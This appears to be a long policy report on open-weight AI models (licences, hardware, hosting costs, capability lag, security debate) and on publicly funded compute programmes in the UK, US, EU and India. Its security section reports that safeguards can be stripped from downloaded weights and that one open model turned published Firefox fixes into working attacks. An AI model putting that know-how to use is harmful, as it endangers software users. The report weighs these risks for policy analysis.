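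The hospital would care more about keeping patient records in the building. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary opposing restrictions on open models, calls a closed provider's confidentiality promises "parchment guarantees" because the customer has to trust the provider to keep them.

The university group would probably want to alter the model. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. Some uses need only a very small model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its example is a good one because an API can't serve a farmer who has no connection.

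The weights do not show how the developer made the model. Nvidia's listing for Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives the size of the training data and the collection method as "Undisclosed". The university group could change how K3 behaves, but it could not rebuild the model or check whether the training data included the answers to the group's own tests.

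*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because the company publishes much, but not all, of their data.

### What the licences allow

The most permissive licences in common use are MIT and Apache 2.0, both originally written for software. They let anyone use, alter and sell the model, and require little more than keeping the licence notice. DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM, three of the main Chinese model families, mostly came out under these licences in 2024 and 2025, according to *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?* by Old Zhang's AI Learning. A recent American example is Inkling-Small, an Apache-licensed model from the start-up Thinking Machines.

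*moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) traces how Moonshot's licences have become stricter. The July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added to the MIT text a requirement that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. The July 2026 licence for K3 also requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to models and has had revenue above $20 million over 12 months. The same two conditions apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's current leading model, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

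The start-up could build a product on K3.1 Pro without asking permission, but a cloud company would probably need permission to host the model for others because, as Interconnected points out, nearly every such company already earns more than $20 million a year.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, went further with its M2.7 model and banned all commercial use without written permission. A hospital or university might still be able to use M2.7 for research, but the start-up would again need a supplier's consent.

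The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must provide the weights, the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but does not always have to publish the data itself.

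By that standard, hardly any well-known "open-source" model qualifies. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the information about data that the definition requires. K3 would also fail because its licence puts conditions on one kind of business. Moonshot does not claim that K3 is open source, and Willison notes that it consistently calls the model "open weight".

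Intermediate labels are less reliable, so customers are better off reading the licence itself. Epoch AI, a research group, marks Kimi K2 Thinking as "restricted use" and the later Kimi K2.5 as "unrestricted", although both licences have the rule about displaying the model's name.

Licences are also hard to enforce against people willing to ignore them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence expressly prohibited. Moonshot's commercial conditions should be easier to enforce, because a large cloud company has to advertise the models it hosts and has assets that a court can reach.

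### How many chips a model needs

A model with one trillion parameters, or weights, takes up 500 gigabytes if each is stored in 4 bits, or half a byte. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the user needs at least seven chips just to hold the model. The chips also need working memory for the text the model is handling, and the amount grows with the length of the documents and the number of simultaneous users.

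Actual models of this size need slightly more. GMI Cloud estimates that Kimi K2.6 takes about 620 gigabytes in its 4-bit form, which only just fits on eight H100s.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, which requires 18 H100 chips. K3 has the same number of parameters, but its file measured 1,561 gigabytes when the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded it, because some parts of the model use more than 4 bits per parameter. Holding that file takes 20 H100s, without counting working memory. Hyperstack ran the model on 32 H100s in four servers, for $64 an hour. The set-ups in Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* use 32 H200s, which have more memory than H100s, or 16 of the newer GB200s or GB300s.

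K3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many small networks. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, it selects 16 of its 896 experts for each token and so uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time. This greatly reduces the computation needed for each answer but does little to reduce the memory needed, because the next token may require different experts.

Buying the 32 H100s at $25,000 each would cost $800,000, before servers, electricity or staff. Renting them at Hyperstack's price would cost about $46,700 a month. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for K3.1 Pro. The start-up, whose model reads 2 billion tokens a month and writes 250 million, would pay Moonshot $6,500 a month. Running the model on rented chips would cost the start-up about seven times as much, and it would also need engineers who could keep 32 chips working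 together. Heavier use would narrow the gap, since the chips cost the same whether they are busy or idle.

An organisation can run a smaller model instead. Inkling-Small fits on a single B300, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But in September, the best open model that fitted on one server scored 10 points below the top model on the index of general ability that Mozilla used, and the best that fitted on one chip scored 23 points below. The hospital may therefore have to accept a noticeably worse model to keep records in the building.

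### Third-party hosts and prices

Most people use large open-weight models through a host, a company that runs the model on its own chips and sells access through an API. Aaron Levie, who heads the software company Box, said in Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*, "No one is running these models on their devices".

A customer who uses a host gives up some privacy but can switch to another host and keep the same model. When Moonshot launched K3 on July 16, for example, it offered the model only on its own service and soon had to pause new subscriptions because of high demand. It published the weights on July 27, and that day seven providers were selling K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that directs requests to different models and hosts.

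Hosts don't have to recover the cost of training, so in theory competition among them should push prices down towards the cost of the chips. The long-term trend fits this. Mozilla calculates that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, although better chips and more efficient models also contributed.

But most of the seven hosts charged the same as Moonshot for K3, $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Moonshot's licence may be one reason, because a host that has to negotiate with Moonshot may also have to pay it. The terms of these agreements are private, and expensive chips could also explain the prices. Moonshot cut its own prices by a third with K3.1 Pro.

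In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output price to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the previous level, which Mozilla describes as the first increase in the list price of an open model. DeepSeek's customers could look for another host, which customers of a closed model often can't do, but all hosts were renting or buying chips in the same tight market.

The price per token can also mislead. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* cites tests in which K3 used so many tokens that it cost an average of $0.94 per task, not much less than the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The start-up should compare the cost of finishing its own tasks.

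A host can also add its own conditions. Databricks forbids customers from using the Kimi models on its platform, or their output, to build competing models. OpenAI and Google impose similar bans on users of their closed models, so a customer who chose Kimi to avoid such a ban would have to find a different host or run the weights itself.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index of general ability to measure the gap between open-weight and closed models on December 3. For each open-weight model, it identified the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

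The lag depends on the date on which it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, and it has grown by a day every day since. It will shrink again with the next strong open release.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* instead reports that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on Epoch's own capabilities index between January and late May 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months. The gap was wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its cyber index, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months for two earlier models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

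Downloadable models may lag in cybersecurity partly because some developers deliberately limit that ability. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. On one of Moonshot's internal tests, the released model solved 81% of problems, while an unrestricted version solved 90.5%.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and the wider gap on private tests suggests that makers of open models gain more from doing so. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi suspected that K3 had benefited in this way and guessed that it was about six months behind.

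Results from actual use also suggest a larger gap than the headline scores do. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models but 13th overall in a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions in which people used models as agents.

Safeguards on closed models distort the comparison in the other direction. When Fable's filters pass a request to a weaker model, testers often score the answer as Fable's. Moonshot reported that this happened on 35% of the tasks when it ran Fable 5 on one long coding test, which K3 won by 42 points to 35. Fable might have done better without its filters, but customers with ordinary accounts can't use it without them. For those whose work often triggers the filters, the practical gap is therefore smaller than the difference in ability.

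These measures exclude models that developers keep for internal use, and they generally compare models running on large clusters. The gap is wider than four months for an organisation with a single server.

### Who releases them and who pays

According to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 are the most capable open-weight models, followed by models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, which makes GLM. All four developers are Chinese. In August, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight. But between May and September 2025, closed providers took 96% of what OpenRouter's customers spent on models.

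A developer that gives away its main product needs another source of money. Moonshot sells subscriptions and API access, and it withheld the weights of both K3 and K3.1 Pro for the first 11 or 12 days. It also has investors, and The Geek's *Moonshot представила Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that it had raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion and hoped to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027. Amazon and Nvidia can pay for open models out of their other businesses, and a free model that needs dozens of chips creates demand for what they sell. A few open models, including a Swiss one, have public funding.

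The Chinese government's reasons for allowing these releases are less clear. According to The Decoder, Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, thinks the main reason is that officials do not see severe risks in AI, and that export controls are part of the reason. Chinese companies lack the chips to serve many foreign customers, but those customers can run downloaded models on their own chips. Ball works for a competitor and was guessing, though his point about chips is plausible.

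Some companies restricted their releases in 2026. Besides the new conditions from Moonshot and MiniMax, Alibaba offered Qwen 3.6-Plus only through an API. Meta, once the best-known American advocate of open weights, did the same with Muse Spark in April. But Thinking Machines released the weights of its Inkling models over the summer, and Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1.

Mozilla reported in September that the US government had debated banning open models and decided against it. The tightening in 2026 therefore came from companies, and most of it looks commercially motivated, apart from Moonshot's removal of cybersecurity data.

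### The security dispute

The first argument for restricting open weights is that nobody can recall them. Moonshot cannot cut off a criminal who runs K3 on machines it doesn't control, and anyone with the weights can remove the developer's safeguards. Özcan and colleagues add that fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken its safeguards, and that standard tests often miss the change.

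Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible harmful uses. The model refused none of them.

Epoch published more worrying evidence in October. Mozilla makes Firefox's security fixes public before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 used such fixes to produce working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla is among the organisations best able to find and repair their own flaws, so less well-prepared software makers presumably face greater danger.

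Many researchers object to judging a release by how dangerous the model is. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a test of "marginal risk" in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The test measures how much a release adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. An analyst first specifies the threat, then works out how serious it already is and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then gathers evidence of what the open model adds, assesses how easily society could defend against the addition, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had not done enough to establish the marginal risk.

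This is a sensible test. A model's ability to explain how a virus spreads is no reason to restrict it if a textbook explains it equally well. AI Frontiers used similar reasoning in August 2025 to argue that even the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages. That argument is harder to defend now, at least for hacking, because a tool can turn a published fix into a working attack for $1,000, which a textbook can't do.

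The result of the test depends on the baseline. GLM-5.3 adds nothing compared with Claude's raw abilities, because Claude is better at hacking. But criminals cannot easily use those abilities. In Anthropic's own test, Claude's filters stopped all 50 hacking attempts from an ordinary account. A weaker model without effective filters may therefore add a lot to what a criminal can get from a closed model.

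The baseline also moves with each release. Suppose ten successive open models each make a certain attack 10% cheaper than the one before. Together they cut its cost by 65%, but an analyst who compares each model only with its predecessor would find each almost harmless and never object. Comparison with existing models can also favour release, because once a model of a given ability is public, blocking a second one of equal ability achieves very little.

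Hardware requirements limit misuse somewhat. A criminal who wants to run K3 needs 20 or more H100s, which usually means renting from a company that can check its customers or cut them off. But this protection does not last. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the frontier within a year or less.

Another argument against restrictions is that they push users towards less supervised models. If American developers may not publish weights, or must block too many requests, hospitals and security firms will download Chinese models instead. The shutdown in June made this more plausible, since it gave every foreign customer a reason to want a model that Washington could not switch off. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, suggested that strong open models like K3 might make the government question whether its reviews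 should slow down Anthropic and OpenAI.

The argument is a stronger case against making closed models hard to use than for publishing more weights. A security team that switches from Claude to a downloaded model leaves a service that monitors misuse, which is a loss. But if the team switches from a Chinese open-weight model to an American one, neither developer can see what it does. The American model might have better safeguards when released, or worry the US government less, but a criminal would choose whichever model was easier to misuse. thezvi objects more bluntly that the existence of one dangerous model is a poor reason to release a more dangerous one.

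### Gated downloads

Some proposals fall between publishing a model's weights and keeping them secret. Özcan and colleagues want the degree of openness to depend on demonstrated safety, so that developers can share more capable models under suitable conditions and withhold them where there is a credible threat. One condition could be a gated download, which gives the weights only to users who pass a check. This would let a hospital run a strong model privately while preventing anonymous users from downloading it.

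When a developer shares a model's weights only with approved applicants, any one of them can leak the file to everyone. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, and copies were circulating online within about two weeks. A developer could reduce the risk by approving fewer organisations and requiring them to keep the weights on secure machines. But a small hospital might not meet those requirements, and a university group that modified the model could not publish its version for others to check.

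Restricting access to a model also achieves little if a competitor publishes an equally capable one without restrictions. Özcan and colleagues warn that one company may freely release a model that another considers too dangerous, because the industry has no common standard. The EU's Code of Practice advises developers of both open and closed models to take basic safety measures before release, but signing it is voluntary.

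AI Frontiers proposes a lighter rule. Developers would be free to publish by default, but the law could require them to have outsiders test a frontier model first, share the results with government institutes and record why they decided to release it. This would keep weights available to people who could never pass a check, and it would give defenders advance warning. It would not stop a developer from publishing a model despite alarming test results.

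Delaying the release of a model's weights might be more practical than vetting every download. A developer could offer a new model through an API for several months, give defenders early access and then publish the weights. A leak would matter less as the release date approached. Moonshot already waits about 12 days, but that is too short to help much with security, given how few fixes Anthropic's public ledger has recorded.

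## Publicly funded compute and how it is shared out

The university group can download a model's weights for free, but it still needs chips to run or modify the model. At the commercial price of March 2026, its 100,000 GPU-hours would have cost $235,000. The same hours can be free on a public machine, but the group has to apply and wait, and its application may be rejected.

### How public money becomes GPU-hours

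*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, sorts public compute into four types. The first is national general-purpose supercomputers, which also run climate models and physics simulations. The second is newer national machines built for AI. The third is a publicly supported network of smaller data centres, which may be privately owned. In the fourth, the government gives users vouchers or subsidies to spend with commercial cloud companies.

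Vouchers are the quickest option to set up because the chips already exist, but they buy less compute when rental prices rise. A budget of $10 million would have bought 5.9 million H100-hours at the one-year contract price of October 2025 and 4.3 million five months later. Davies and Vipra warn that vouchers may simply subsidise the big cloud companies. A distributed network could help smaller domestic providers, but nobody has yet shown that one works with very large investments.

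A government that builds its own supercomputer is protected from rising rental prices but risks having it stand idle. Britain's Isambard-AI cost £225 million (about $300 million) and has about 5,500 Nvidia chips. If the chips are in use 90% of the time for five years, the purchase works out at about $1.40 per GPU-hour, plus any running costs that the £225 million does not cover. If they are in use only half the time, the figure rises to $2.50, more than the market price in March.

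### From the call to a running job

Suppose the group belongs to a British university and wants time on the AI Research Resource, which consists of the supercomputers Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Lloyd (2026) confirmed in *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to parliament, that the resource is free for scientists, public bodies, start-ups and other small companies in the UK. The group is therefore eligible, but it also needs a call to be open. On July 17, the government's page *AI Research Resource* (2026) listed the open access call as closed, so a group that finished its proposal a week later would have had to look for another route or wait.

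The proposal has to explain what the group wants to find out and why this takes 100,000 GPU-hours. A short trial run is the best evidence for that figure. If one experiment takes 2,000 GPU-hours and the group plans 50, reviewers can check the total.

Public supercomputing centres generally review a proposal's technical and scientific sides separately. Technical staff check whether the software will run on the machine and use many chips efficiently. For example, Isambard pairs its Nvidia chips with Arm processors, so a group applying to use it would have to rebuild any programs compiled for ordinary servers. The group could easily justify a request for 64 chips if it wanted to fully fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B, which takes at least 41.

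*Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026) reports that a committee within UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, decides who gets time through scientific review. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, told Olson that reviewers rank applications by quality and check them against government priorities. The group's work on medical scans would probably do well on both counts. A project outside those priorities might need a higher quality score.

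An award is a budget of hours with an end date. The group submits each job to a scheduler, a program that starts the job once enough chips are free at the same time. It does not have 64 chips reserved for its own use. Isambard is more than 90% full, which leaves fewer than 550 chips free on average. A 64-chip job can often fit, while a 1,000-chip job has to wait for others to finish. Operators also tend to limit how long one job may run, so the group would save its half-trained model at intervals and rejoin the queue when a job reaches the limit.

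A group that receives public compute reports afterwards on how it used the hours. Davies and Vipra found that the most common conditions on users were that they publish openly and use particular licences for what they produce. These conditions are little burden to a university, but a start-up may not want to publish a model it hopes to sell.

### Britain's AI Research Resource

The first stage of the resource cost £250 million. In the *UK Compute Roadmap* (July 2025), UK ministers plan to spend more than £1 billion to make it 20 times larger by 2030, and have set aside up to £750 million more for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Cambridge has already had an upgrade. According to the science and technology department's release *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026), £36 million was to increase its capacity sixfold by the spring, using new chips from AMD,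 Nvidia's main rival.

Britain is also spreading public compute across several sites. ITPro's *Four national compute resources launched for cutting-edge science and research* describes a £76 million plan for machines at Birmingham, Cambridge, Edinburgh and University College London, with funding for staff until 2031. UKRI wants to simplify applications so that people who have never used a supercomputer can get access.

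The government published an evaluation of the AI Research Resource in November 2026. *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises the findings of the consultancy London Economics, which called the speed of the set-up "remarkable". Researchers at 43 universities ran 414 projects. About two-fifths of users said access had led to new products, services or other innovations, and the vast majority thought the benefits outweighed the time they spent getting access.

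These answers are encouraging, but they come from people who had received valuable compute for free. A survey of users also leaves out applicants who were refused and researchers who never applied. The most useful result for judging the policy comes from a separate survey in May 2026, which Olson cites, where 87% of Isambard's users said they could not have done their work without free access. Even if some exaggerated, most of the machine's time probably did not replace compute that users would have bought anyway.

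A companion report estimates that Britain's public spending on AI compute returns £6 for every £1. London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK’s national supercomputer* (2026) estimates a return of £8.30 for an older general-purpose machine. Public bodies commissioned both studies, and such estimates depend heavily on how much of the research would have happened anyway. The two figures are therefore a weak basis for choosing between an AI machine and a general-purpose one.

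### The American pilot and the regional hubs

The main American programme for academics is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which the National Science Foundation started in January 2024. It draws on many providers instead of one central machine, so a group may get time on a university supercomputer, credits with a cloud company or access to a commercial model. Davies and Vipra put the pilot's funding at $30 million from the federal government and $80 million from companies, much of it in kind. Companies supplied nearly three-quarters of the resources, and what they chose to offer limited what the reviewers could award.

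By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 projects with help from over 25 companies, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. That month the foundation announced an operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with its counterpart in Texas. The centre will run a national portal, coordinate the providers and train users. This should help small groups, which would otherwise have to learn a different system for each provider.

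The operations centre is also supposed to turn the pilot into a lasting service, but Congress has not given NAIRR a permanent legal basis. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 that would do so. Until such a law passes, a research group cannot safely plan a four-year doctorate around the programme.

In August the National Science Foundation (NSF) also announced $100 million for regional hubs, where state and local governments, universities, companies and charities will share compute, data and training. A hub can reach colleges that rarely win time on national machines, and its partners will presumably have a say in who uses it. But $100 million is a third of what Britain paid for Isambard, and the hubs have to train people as well as supply compute.

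Universities have meanwhile lost much larger sums in federal research money. Nadworny (2026), in *After his university cutbacks, Trump announces $100 million for STEM researchers*, reports that the Trump administration has cancelled or paused more than $11 billion of it in two years. Free GPU-hours are of little use to a group that can no longer pay staff to run experiments.

### The EU's AI factories and gigafactories

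The EU and its member states pool money to buy supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, with each side paying half. According to Davies and Vipra, half of the capacity is reserved for researchers from across the EU, and member states decide who gets the rest. Researchers in a country with no large machine can therefore apply to use one elsewhere.

EuroHPC's AI factories combine a supercomputer with staff, data and training, and are meant for start-ups as much as for scientists. EuroHPC had selected 19 of them by October 2025. Under its rules that year, a newcomer could request up to 5,000 GPU-hours through a simple "playground" route, and a more experienced company could request up to 50,000 through a "fast lane". Larger requests went through a fuller review. Separate routes are sensible because a start-up that needs a few chips soon should not have to compete with a national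 laboratory that wants thousands the following year.

In 2025 the European Commission proposed building up to five AI gigafactories, each with around 100,000 advanced chips, compared with about 24,000 in JUPITER in Germany, the largest EuroHPC machine at the time. The Commission hoped to raise €20 billion for them and had received 76 expressions of interest by June 2025. Private investors would pay for much of the construction and would want to recover their money from paying customers, so the gigafactories are likely to offer universities less free computing time than EuroHPC supercomputers do.

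The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act concerns Europe's total supply of compute, most of which is private. The Commission announced its plans for the act in April 2025, aiming to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. More data centres could make compute cheaper to rent and shorten waits, but they would not by themselves reserve any computing time for universities.

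### India's subsidised chips

India relies mainly on private data centres. Under the IndiaAI Mission, the government invites providers to bid, agrees prices with them and pays up to 40% of an approved user's bill. In 2025 it had signed up providers with more than 34,000 chips. It later put the average subsidised price at about ₹65 per GPU-hour, or roughly 75 cents. At that rate the university group's 100,000 hours would cost about $75,000, though H100s may cost more because the average covers several kinds of chip.

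Users pay part of the bill, so unlike Isambard's users, they have a reason not to hold chips they do not need. But a group without $75,000 gets nothing, however good its proposal is.

The Indian government still has to choose whom to subsidise. In 2025 it awarded the start-up Sarvam 4,096 H100s for six months to build an Indian language model. That is about 18 million GPU-hours, enough for 180 projects the size of the university group's. Davies and Vipra's interviewees said it was difficult to set fair criteria in India, where both companies and research institutions can apply. The scheme also does not reach everyone who needs it, and some growing Indian start-ups still have to sign long commercial contracts.

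### Credits donated by companies

The American government increasingly relies on companies to supply the compute for its research programmes. Its Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, uses AI to speed up scientific research. In October 2026 eleven companies pledged it $2.4 billion in compute credits and software. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google.

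The White House did not state how long the credits would last, how agencies would divide them or how the companies had calculated their value. The valuation method matters because in mid-October $100 million would have bought about 36 million H100-hours at the price customers were paying, but 28 million at the median advertised price. It is also unclear how much of the total was new, since Google Cloud had already promised the mission $40 million in model tokens and cloud credits in July.

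A cloud credit costs the donor much less than its face value if the chips would otherwise have stood idle. The donor also benefits because researchers learn to use its products. A group that builds its software around one company's cloud may have to pay full price there once the credits run out.

The Genesis Mission would not suit the university group well. Mississippi State University's applicant guide, *Genesis Mission*, puts the larger 2026 awards at $6 million to $15 million over three years. Each team needed a partner from a national laboratory and another from industry. The group wants compute worth a few hundred thousand dollars and would have to find both partners before it could apply. The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* reports that the government chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, a success rate below 6%. These were research awards,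 so the rate is only a rough guide to the odds of winning compute alone.

Members of the Genesis Mission's consortium can also get shared compute through agreements with the Energy Department, its laboratories and other members, according to Everglade's *The Genesis Mission*. To do so, they have to find a partner and negotiate terms, which favours universities that already work with a national laboratory.

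Britain also accepts donated access. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, reports that a new biosecurity programme will get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. Biosecurity researchers need to test the leading closed models, which no public supercomputer can provide, but they will depend on the companies whose models they may have to criticise.

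### National Compute's pooled grid

National Compute, a new American company, wants to make compute from many providers available through a single network, according to a Politico report relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Customers will be able to buy compute as they need it, reserve capacity for large projects or connect their own machines, and they will pay only for what they use. Its backers include the cloud companies Vultr and Crusoe, several universities and venture capital funds. The company has secured 750 megawatts of capacity and wants 2 gigawatts by 2030.

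On October 7 Politico reported that National Compute would donate $100 million in credits to the Genesis Mission. The White House's list the next day included $100 million from AMP, a compute start-up, but not National Compute. Anjney Midha founded AMP and co-founded National Compute, and the two companies have almost the same capacity target, so Politico and the White House were probably referring to the same donation.

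AMP contracts with cloud companies for capacity and shares it among research teams. It does not own chips or data centres. In Sources' *The 'AI Coachella' prof's plan for the data center backlash*, Midha describes the arrangement as "kind of like a dorm meal plan". Investors had committed $1.3 billion by the spring. AMP expected to have 200 megawatts running by the end of 2026, which suggests that much of National Compute's 750 megawatts is not yet available.

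Like the Y Combinator cluster, the pool could help a group that wants 64 chips for only 65 days. National Compute is a private company that can choose its customers and set its prices, although it compares its network to the electricity grid and the interstate highways. The government can decide who gets the donated credits. For the rest of the capacity, universities are ordinary customers unless the company has promised its academic backers better terms.

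National Compute also plans to give each public-sector user $100 in credits. That would pay for about 36 hours on one H100 at October's price, which is enough to test some code.

### What a small national machine can do

OpenAI had an estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Isambard, whose chips are of the same generation as the H100, has roughly 0.3% of that capacity. OpenAI's fleet could do a year of Isambard's work in 28 hours and the university group's whole project in less than four minutes. Twenty Isambards would have had only about 6% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, and that capacity will grow by 2030.

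A 90-day training run on 20,000 chips uses 43 million GPU-hours. Supplying them would take all of Isambard's capacity for almost eleven months. No committee is likely to suspend hundreds of other projects for that long, so Isambard is not a realistic place to train a frontier model.

Most research needs far less compute than training a frontier model. Isambard has enough chips to fine-tune more than 100 copies of Llama 3.1 405B at the same time. Olson describes Oxford researchers who use it to develop personalised cancer vaccines and a team at Imperial College London that wants to detect Alzheimer's disease with an early blood test. Neither team needs a model that can also write software and prove theorems. Researchers can also train small models from scratch, repeat other people's experiments or study why an open-weight model behaves as it does. They cannot learn much this way about abilities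 that appear only in the largest closed models. To study those, they need access from the developer.

Forecasts of how much public compute a country needs should be treated with caution. According to Salmon, the consultancy Technopolis estimated for the British government that the UK uses 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. Current usage on that scale would require about four million H100s running all year, more than twice OpenAI's fleet. Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of demand for advanced compute, but Isambard can supply only about 0.15% of 33 billion hours, so the two estimates can hardly refer to the same demand. Isambard's full queue is better evidence that Britain needs more compute.

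### Slow purchases and ageing chips

Slow government purchasing is a problem for public compute because AI chips age fast. Britain's record on speed is mixed. The evaluation praised how quickly the AI Research Resource started, though the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* response had promised access in early 2025 and the full launch came in July. The Edinburgh supercomputer has fared much worse. The government paused an earlier version that would have cost around £900 million, then revived the project with a smaller budget. The main cause of the pause was a dispute about whether the previous government had funded the project, so faster purchasing rules would not have helped much.

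In the world ranking of supercomputers, Isambard fell from 11th to 15th in the year to November 2026, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. A lower ranking does not slow the jobs that researchers run on these machines. Age becomes a problem when new models no longer fit on the old chips or when electricity costs more than the results are worth. Cambridge has dealt with this by adding new chips to an existing site, which is quicker than building a new one.

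### Full machines

The evaluation found that Isambard's capacity was sufficient in the first period but that demand was starting to strain it, partly because Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund, also gives its start-ups time on the machines. Olson reports that, for some projects, applicants have asked for ten times the computing time available.

McIntosh-Smith opposes charging a fee because it would push out some socially valuable projects. This is a good reason not to charge universities, but a weaker reason not to charge companies, whose fees could pay for more chips.

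### The same suppliers

Countries that own their supercomputers can still depend on Nvidia, whose chips run Isambard and much of EuroHPC's network. Some of Davies and Vipra's interviewees argued that a government that insists on AI hardware has fewer sellers to choose from and less bargaining power. Dawn is a partial exception. It started with Intel chips in 2023 and now has AMD chips as well. This gives Britain an alternative if one supplier raises its prices, but researchers have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips.

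Owning the machine protects users from some risks they face elsewhere. A cloud company cannot move the university group down the queue to serve a bigger customer. The US government could refuse to license the next shipment of chips, but it could not switch off Isambard as easily as it stopped access to Claude in June.

### Companies that could pay

About a quarter of Isambard's computing time goes to companies, mostly small ones. At the commercial price in March, that share is worth about $25 million a year. One of the companies, Cosine, is training a language model that it plans to sell to banks, phone companies and weapons manufacturers. British banks may benefit from a domestic supplier, but they can afford to pay for one, and Cosine's investors will keep the profits.

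In the United States, companies were the largest group in the first Genesis awards, with 157 of the 342 participating institutions, according to Skinner. The count does not show how much money each received or how many could have paid for the work themselves.

A government can ask for shares or part of the profits in return for compute. Davies and Vipra found that public programmes rarely do, because most began as support for basic research. Sovereign AI does invest in start-ups as well as giving them compute, so taxpayers can gain if a company succeeds. The same terms would suit a company like Cosine better than a free allocation, and they would not exclude a young company with no money.

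## Publicly funded models

A research group with free time on a public supercomputer still needs a model, and the best ones belong to companies that can change their terms. Some governments now help pay for their own models. George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, gave a common reason in October: other countries could cut off the foreign systems Britain uses, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*.

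### The idea of a public option

A public option is a service that a public body funds and offers to everyone alongside private ones, like a town library alongside bookshops. It guarantees a minimum level of service to people whom private suppliers refuse or price out. It should also restrain private suppliers' prices, because customers with a decent alternative can refuse to pay high ones. The size of this effect depends on the quality of the public service. For example, a public model that can summarise letters but can't repair software will hold down prices only for simple tasks like the first.

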